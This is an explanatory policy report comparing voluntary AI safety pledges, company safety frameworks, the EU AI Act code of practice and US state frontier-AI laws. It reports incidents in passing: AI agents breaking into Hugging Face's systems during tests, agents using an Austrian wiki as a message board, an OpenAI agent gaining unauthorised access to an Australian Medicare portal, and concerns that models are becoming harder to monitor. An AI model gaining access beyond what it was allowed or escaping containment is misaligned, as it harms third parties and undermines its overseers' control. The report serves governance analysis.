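The key sentence of the accord begins "we believe each company should implement" and then lists the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States objects to the words "believe" and "should". The committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official argues that any government lawyer would strike both words from such an agreement, because nothing a company does can prove the statement false. For example, a signatory with no external auditor can still sincerely believe that each company should have one.

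"Will" is different because it describes future conduct. The signatories use it once, in the accord's only promise worded as an obligation, to say that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The text doesn't define "regularly", but if two years passed without a meeting, anyone could say that they had broken the promise.

This criticism goes slightly too far, because the accord's last sentence is stronger than its first. The signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that never engaged an auditor would be breaking that commitment, but the accord sets no deadline, so the company could always say it was still looking for one. PYMNTS, a business news site, also points out that companies don't have to publish their audit results.

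### What the record shows

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang, Huang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

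The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. (The individual scores in the paper give the September group only 42.9 per cent, but 44.6 is the figure consistent with the overall average, so one of the individual scores is probably a misprint.)

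The gap between the two groups may mean that the latecomers wanted the credit for signing without the work. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so time doesn't explain the gap well. But the September group included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which mainly sell business software, and some of the promises make little sense for a company that trains few models of its own. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tailoring commitments to a company's role. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4 per cent, so the companies with the most dangerous models had also documented the most.

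Companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, a contrast that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also draws. The average for marking was 92.2 per cent, but this overstates their performance because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points anyway. The average for weight security was 17 per cent, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, which is too high for the company scores it reports.) All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government.

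Scores like these measure disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Apart from the reports on new models, the companies had not promised to publish anything about how they met their commitments. A point can also overstate what a company has done. Meta earned one for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also do not show whether the pledge changed what a company did.

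OpenAI's later conduct illustrates the problem. Duball recounts in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the company had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to internal emails the newspaper saw, executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had the best public record of the 16 companies at the end of 2024, but its public documents would not have revealed those emails.

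The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models, shows that twelve of the twenty signatories have. Six have not published one: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to meet the commitment.

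The deadline seems to have helped. Wildeford wrote *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* from the Paris summit in February 2025, as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published their frameworks. xAI's was at first only a draft, and an earlier version of METR's list still had Nvidia among the companies without one. Even so, most of the leading Western developers published a framework by the deadline, which was the one step that anyone could check. The 2026 accord contains no comparable requirement.

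Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored low, which Stelling and colleagues concede may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Their main complaint is that many commitments are too vague for a reader to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. A company can therefore comply fully with the Seoul pledge by publishing a framework whose commitments can't be checked.

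### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several of these frameworks also let the company loosen its requirements if other developers are careless. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage the most severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

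Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause within a day or so. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on how it meets the requirements of Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Some practices in the framework go beyond those requirements, and only the company's own clauses govern them. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

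Anthropic went further and reorganised its whole policy around the problem. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Anthropic says the earlier policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI, an AI governance research institute, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

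What Anthropic recommends for all developers differs greatly in places from what it plans to do itself. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to create a new biological weapon, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The argument would have to cover harm from attackers who steal the model, which would probably require security good enough to stop well-funded and well-staffed groups. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections, or stronger ones, to a wider range of uses, and to share what it learns about specific threats with policymakers.

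An appendix then lists what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. Two of its promises involve delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or that dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
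- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection, and will delay until it can.

The appendix does not cover a close race in which one capable rival is careless. People worry most about this case, and in it Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

### Conditional cooperation or a licence to follow the least careful

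Such clauses may be honest, since a company that would give way under competitive pressure does better to admit it in advance than to make a promise it will break. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

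The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, where one careless developer can undo the work of all the others. Each developer then needs reassurance about its rivals, and a public promise to be as careful as the rest can provide some. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works this way, because it gives those competitors a reason to show that they are careful. OpenAI's clause contains no such promise and only describes when the company may do less.

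The argument is weaker for accidents, because each developer's precautions reduce the risk regardless of what the others do. Suppose nine of ten developers have cut their yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 0.5 per cent, while the tenth remains at 1 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 5.4 per cent. If the nine relax their precautions one after another, each adds less than half a percentage point and can say that its contribution is small, but together they raise the risk to 9.6 per cent.

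This is the danger in what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little to the risks other companies already impose. OpenAI's test of whether a change meaningfully increases the overall risk is open to the same objection if each company applies it only to itself. Anthropic has set some conditions on using this argument. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

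Anthropic commits unconditionally to keep up its protections against misuse for weapons, even though a careless rival could make them pointless. Its precautions against a model that might sabotage the company's own work help whatever others do, but here it firmly commits only to describe the model, its monitoring and the level of risk in public reports. It expects to meet its stricter recommendation for such models but doesn't guarantee it. The distinction between misuse and accidents therefore doesn't determine which of its promises are unconditional.

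The companies also decide for themselves whether a rival has been careless enough. OpenAI's clause leaves the confirmation to OpenAI, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. A company under commercial pressure is likely to read unclear evidence in its own favour. The duty to stop that these companies accepted in Seoul also contains no exception for what rivals do. A company can reconcile its clause with this duty by changing its thresholds, since the Seoul text allows approaches to evolve, but a threshold that loosens when a competitor misbehaves offers much less than the signatories seemed to promise in 2024.

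Companies can also rewrite the clauses. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in under three years, four of them after the February 2026 rewrite. Several of the recent changes tightened it, for instance by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a risk report. Whether conditional clauses amount to cooperation or to permission to abandon restraint therefore depends less on their wording than on what companies do when restraint hurts their business.

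### Anthropic's delay as a test

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic would use the time to work on security and alignment, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Smaller-scale research continues.

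The delay counts against the most cynical reading of the 2026 policy, that Anthropic only wanted permission to follow the least careful developer. Anthropic had just spent a year explaining why it could not promise to stop alone, but it slowed down anyway, as its policy allows it to do outside the listed scenarios.

But one developer's restraint slows the field very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks that Anthropic waits. The estimate comes from a model and covers only timing. Six weeks of security work could still make Anthropic's own next model less likely to cause an accident or be stolen. The small estimated effect on the field supports Anthropic's claim that a single company can't do much, and it fits Gan's result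 that rivals slow down only partly when one laboratory slows down by itself.

The effect would be larger if rivals followed. On 5 December, five days after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether OpenAI, Google or anyone else would. The accord that all three had signed two months earlier gives them no reason to, since it sets no pace and doesn't require companies to respond when another one waits.

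### The case for voluntary rules

Defenders of voluntary rules argue first that pledges can be adopted faster than laws. The accord came at the end of a summer in which AI models had broken into outside systems during tests. Congress was deadlocked, and President Trump opposed federal legislation. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier House AI task force's proposals already obsolete, partly because the technology had moved on. A statute can become outdated in the same way and is harder to revise than a pledge.

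They also value flexibility. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, praises the accord for letting companies choose their own auditors without a government licence. An auditor can find a flaw before it does harm, and if something does go wrong, the audit trail can help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. Wildeford adds that regulators rarely know in advance which rules will work. Airlines showed which rules were practical by adopting safety practices voluntarily before the US government made them compulsory. Voluntary standards can acquire some legal force without a statute, because courts that hear negligence cases often ask what careful companies in the same industry do.

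Wildeford doubts that AI leaves enough time to turn good practice into law. Aviation had decades to do this, whereas AI models have gone from guessing to expert performance on some tasks within two or three years. Other industries also learned from disasters they survived. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to legislate. Companies also go back on their word when competition increases. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

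The defenders respond to the lack of penalties by pointing to the Federal Trade Commission. Cato argues that the commission could punish a company for failing to live up to a public commitment, which would make self-regulation partly enforceable. But a deception case needs a specific statement, and most of the accord offers few. The final sentence, in which the companies commit to the four layers, is a better basis for a case, though probably only against a company that had no auditor or no committee at all.

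The government has also shown little sign of wanting to use this power. It announced no enforcement mechanism with the accord, and when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission. Cato worries about the opposite risk, that officials could impose sanctions with little justification, because the accord doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. Those sanctions could perhaps even keep the company's models off the market. A signatory could then face harsher treatment for breaking a vague promise than it would under a statute with a fixed fine.

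Even a well-enforced pledge would bind only the companies that made it. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier laboratory declined to sign. A court might eventually hold the laboratory to the accord as industry custom, but only after someone sued. Until then, it could compete with the six signatories without paying for audits.

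## The EU AI Act and the code that some companies declined to sign

Unlike a laboratory outside the White House accord, a developer that refuses to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice still has legal duties under the AI Act. The code describes one way to meet them.

### Duties in the Act, measures in the code

The Act's main duties for general-purpose AI models are in Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. As a rough test, the Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

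The current text of *Article 53*, published by the European Commission, requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give useful information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

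Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much computation, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

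Article 55 adds four duties, which apply regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay", whereas US state laws set fixed deadlines. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and misuse.

These duties are broad: the Act requires companies to reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify how many tests they must run or which attackers their security must withstand. The code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the code adds much of the precision to an obligation that comes from the Act.

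The code is also temporary, since European technical standards should eventually replace it. A company that follows those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, a benefit that following the code does not provide.

### One model, with and without a signature

Suppose two companies each offer Europeans a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and only one of them has signed the code. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued shortly after the code explain how their positions differ:

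| | Signer | Non-signer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Within two weeks | Within two weeks |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Proof of compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they satisfy the Act |
| Supervision | AI Office mainly checks that the company follows the code | Company may face more demands for information and for access to the model |
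| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Reduction of a fine | Possible for commitments carried out under the code | Not on this ground |

A company that does not sign the code may choose other tests and safeguards, but the Commission suggests that it justify them with a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with those in the code. The code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. A company may also sign some chapters and not others. It then has to prove compliance in its own way only on the subjects it left out.

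### Who signed, and why Meta refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and several smaller European developers. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Nvidia and every major Chinese developer were missing from the list.

This pattern differs from the record on voluntary pledges. Mistral never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, yet it signed the European code. Meta signed all three major pledges and published a framework, but refused to sign the code, which is the only one of these texts that a regulator monitors.

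Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said Meta wouldn't sign because the code creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Under the Commission's guidelines, signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies. It should also expect more questions, because the AI Office will know less about what the company is doing.

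The code could go beyond the Act's requirements, as Kaplan says, and still be proper. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged that following the code is an adequate way to comply with the Act. That doesn't mean every measure in it is necessary, and a company that finds a measure excessive can decline to sign and meet the Act's duty another way. Kaplan's objection about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a company outside the code has to design its own measures and wait for the Commission to decide whether they are adequate, which probably leaves it with more uncertainty.

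### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

In the meantime, the EU amended the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, to December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products were postponed to August 2028. The amendments did not change Article 53, and enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. A company that breaks this ban can be fined up to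 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum rate for breaking the rules on systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, order them to reduce risks, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. It can also fine a company with a turnover of €100 billion up to €3 billion, thousands of times the limit for one violation of California's SB 53. A company can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

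Before using these powers, the Commission turns to informal technical talks, which its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the AI Office's "first tool of choice". It also normally holds a formal dialogue with a company before ordering it to do anything. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the company can offer commitments in that dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. This is another way for soft law to become binding, company by company.

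The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late for the first requests, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported a spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

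One kind of request concerned safety, including outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received copyright and transparency requests because they had published no summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. AFP gives the same figure for all the requests together, so it is unclear how many companies received safety questions.

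The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Cornelißen traces its first steps. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew of the episode weeks before the company acknowledged it. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

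In October, after meeting with its panel of independent scientists, the Commission sent both companies questions about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

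Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said formal proceedings may follow in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. By early December, it had fined nobody under these rules.

### Whether refusing the code is free-riding

Refusing to sign the code doesn't by itself make Meta a free-rider. A non-signer has the same safety duties as a signer and faces the same maximum fine. If Meta meets those duties in its own way, it contributes as much as the signers do and probably has more paperwork.

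A non-signer would free-ride if its own measures were cheaper and weaker than the code's and the Commission failed to notice. Whether the Commission notices depends on how well the AI Office can check what companies tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about the computing power a company used or its test results. The AI Office also has a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report possible violations.

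But signers also report on their own conduct, so a company can sign and still free-ride. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that may now face formal proceedings, both signed the code in full. The Commission seems to be responding more to incidents than to who signed, although it hasn't said whether it has also sent questions to Meta, which disclosed a similar incident.

Companies that owed a training-data summary and never published one avoided work that their competitors did, which is unfair to those competitors. But a missing summary mostly harms copyright holders and barely changes the risk of a catastrophe. xAI's choice also barely changes that risk, because the company accepted the Safety and Security chapter and left out the other two.

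Free-riding was easiest between August 2025 and August 2026, when the Act's duties applied but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring them. Signers had publicly promised to follow the code, while a non-signer could have done very little at no legal risk. The Commission tried to discourage this by warning that it would fine companies still not complying when its powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's first months of enforcement will influence whether companies take the code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture.

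### Models outside the market

The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. Offering the model through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API counts as placing it on the market. A developer from outside the EU has to appoint a representative in the EU. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the copyright duty applies even to training that took place abroad. The Act therefore reaches much further than a pledge, but it doesn't cover a model that its developer sells only in other countries.

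Models that a company keeps for its own use are harder to classify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal uses that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. The exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a company that used one in its European offices might well have to comply with the Act. A company that uses an unreleased model only in California has a much stronger argument that it has placed nothing on the EU market.

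This gap matters because a model can do harm before its release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told the press that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

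On that interpretation, the law would apply only after containment had failed, too late to require the precautions that might have prevented the escape. The Commission has another argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest if the developer later sells the model in Europe. If it never does, the company can reply that it owed no duty. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this.

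### Worldwide adoption and delayed releases

The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* predicts that the Act could set a global standard, as the EU's data-protection law did for privacy. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect, Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread through the market. A company that wants European customers must follow EU rules when serving them, and it may be cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to run two versions of its business.

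Only some of the Act's duties are likely to spread this way. Securing a model's weights protects the same file wherever the customers are. A dangerous-capability test costs the same however many countries the developer sells the model in, and its results are equally useful in each. But a company can make its filters on what users may ask stricter in Paris than in Singapore. Incident reports go to the AI Office, and governments elsewhere learn of them only if someone passes them on.

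OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 is some evidence of such spreading, since it covers both Californian law and the European code, which suggests a single set of safety practices. But it is hard to credit the EU with those practices, because most leading Western developers had published their Seoul frameworks months before the code existed, and California requires frameworks too. The code may still have made existing practices firmer and more uniform.

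Companies have also delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. In 2024, Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features the same year because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and brought them to European iPhones in spring 2025.

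These cases show that companies will delay a product or do without European users when a rule is burdensome enough. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because all three began before its duties for general-purpose models applied, and the disputes mainly concerned privacy and competition. Most of the leading American developers have since signed the code, which would make little sense if they planned to leave. US restrictions can also keep a model out of Europe. Cornelißen recalls that those on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how suddenly Europeans can lose access.

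Most large Western developers will probably comply with the Act to keep access to the European market, and their safety work also benefits people elsewhere. A developer with few European customers has less reason to comply. If it stays out of the market, Europeans can't use its model but still face the risk, because someone in another country can use it to attack a European hospital.

Enforcement could also strain the EU's relations with the United States. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, is also seeking AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations rather than relying on the EU's market alone, because incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders.

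## United States: state laws without a federal statute

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Its binding duties written for frontier developers come from three states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch for frontier models. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, left both requirements out of SB 53.

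### What the three laws require

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The statute, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model that states facts such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Their safety frameworks must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

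The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act repeats most of this word for word but is slightly stricter in places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and the state must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
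| If there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with more duties than California |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

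The largest difference is that Illinois requires audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. The technology supplier Carahsoft says that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The White House accord lets companies keep their audits private. However, each company writes its own framework, so a company with a weak one could still pass the Illinois audit.

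New York's registration rule is the strictest as written. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but doesn't cover the safety of its models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reported in November that registration had opened.

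Only California has an enforcement record so far, and it is limited. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it had complied, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

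### A capable developer below the revenue line

Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations that matches the best on the market. Its revenue last year was $200 million, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must still publish the short report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California also forbids it to punish whistleblowers. But it escapes:

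- writing, publishing and following a safety framework
- publishing summaries of its risk assessments, and sending the state summaries on internal use
- running an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, which California and Illinois require
- registering with New York and Illinois and paying their fees
- the annual audit in Illinois
- the fines in the California and New York laws.

The RAISE Act's fines apply only to large frontier developers, even for failure to report an incident. The start-up must therefore report an incident within 72 hours, but the Attorney General can't seek the Act's fine if it never does. California's fines have the same limit, so the start-up's duty to report is legally binding but has little more force than a pledge.

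California's legislature explained the exemption in the statute's findings as a way to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The cost of lawyers, documentation and audits doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's sales, so the same duties would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Heavy rules can also protect established companies from new competitors, a concern that Fortune (2026) raised in August when OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53.

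The objection to the revenue test is that the start-up is at the frontier. Revenue measures what a company can afford, but the danger depends on what its model can do, and misuse requires only one poorly protected model. The test also lags, since a company whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. The legislature acknowledges in the same findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

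The earlier text of New York's law used a different test, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That test would probably have covered a well-funded start-up with few customers, but not companies that can't afford such training runs.

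The exemption is reasonable for quarterly summaries and registration fees, but much harder to justify for concealing an incident. An incident report takes little work to write, and the danger to the public doesn't depend on how much the developer earns.

### One breach and four deadlines

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

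OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. The table assumes that the breach was reportable under each set of rules, that all the rules were already in force, and that the deadlines ran from 12 August. The European deadline comes from the code of practice, which OpenAI signed. The code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

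| Government | Time allowed | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 15 August |
| European Union | 5 days | 17 August |
| California | 15 days | 27 August |

Even California would have heard about the breach two weeks before Australia did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay to reporters in New York (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI told the government that it had spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

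Of the 83 days of delay, 54 passed before OpenAI noticed the incident on 12 August, so a reporting deadline could have shortened only the last 29. Australia then added its own delay. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

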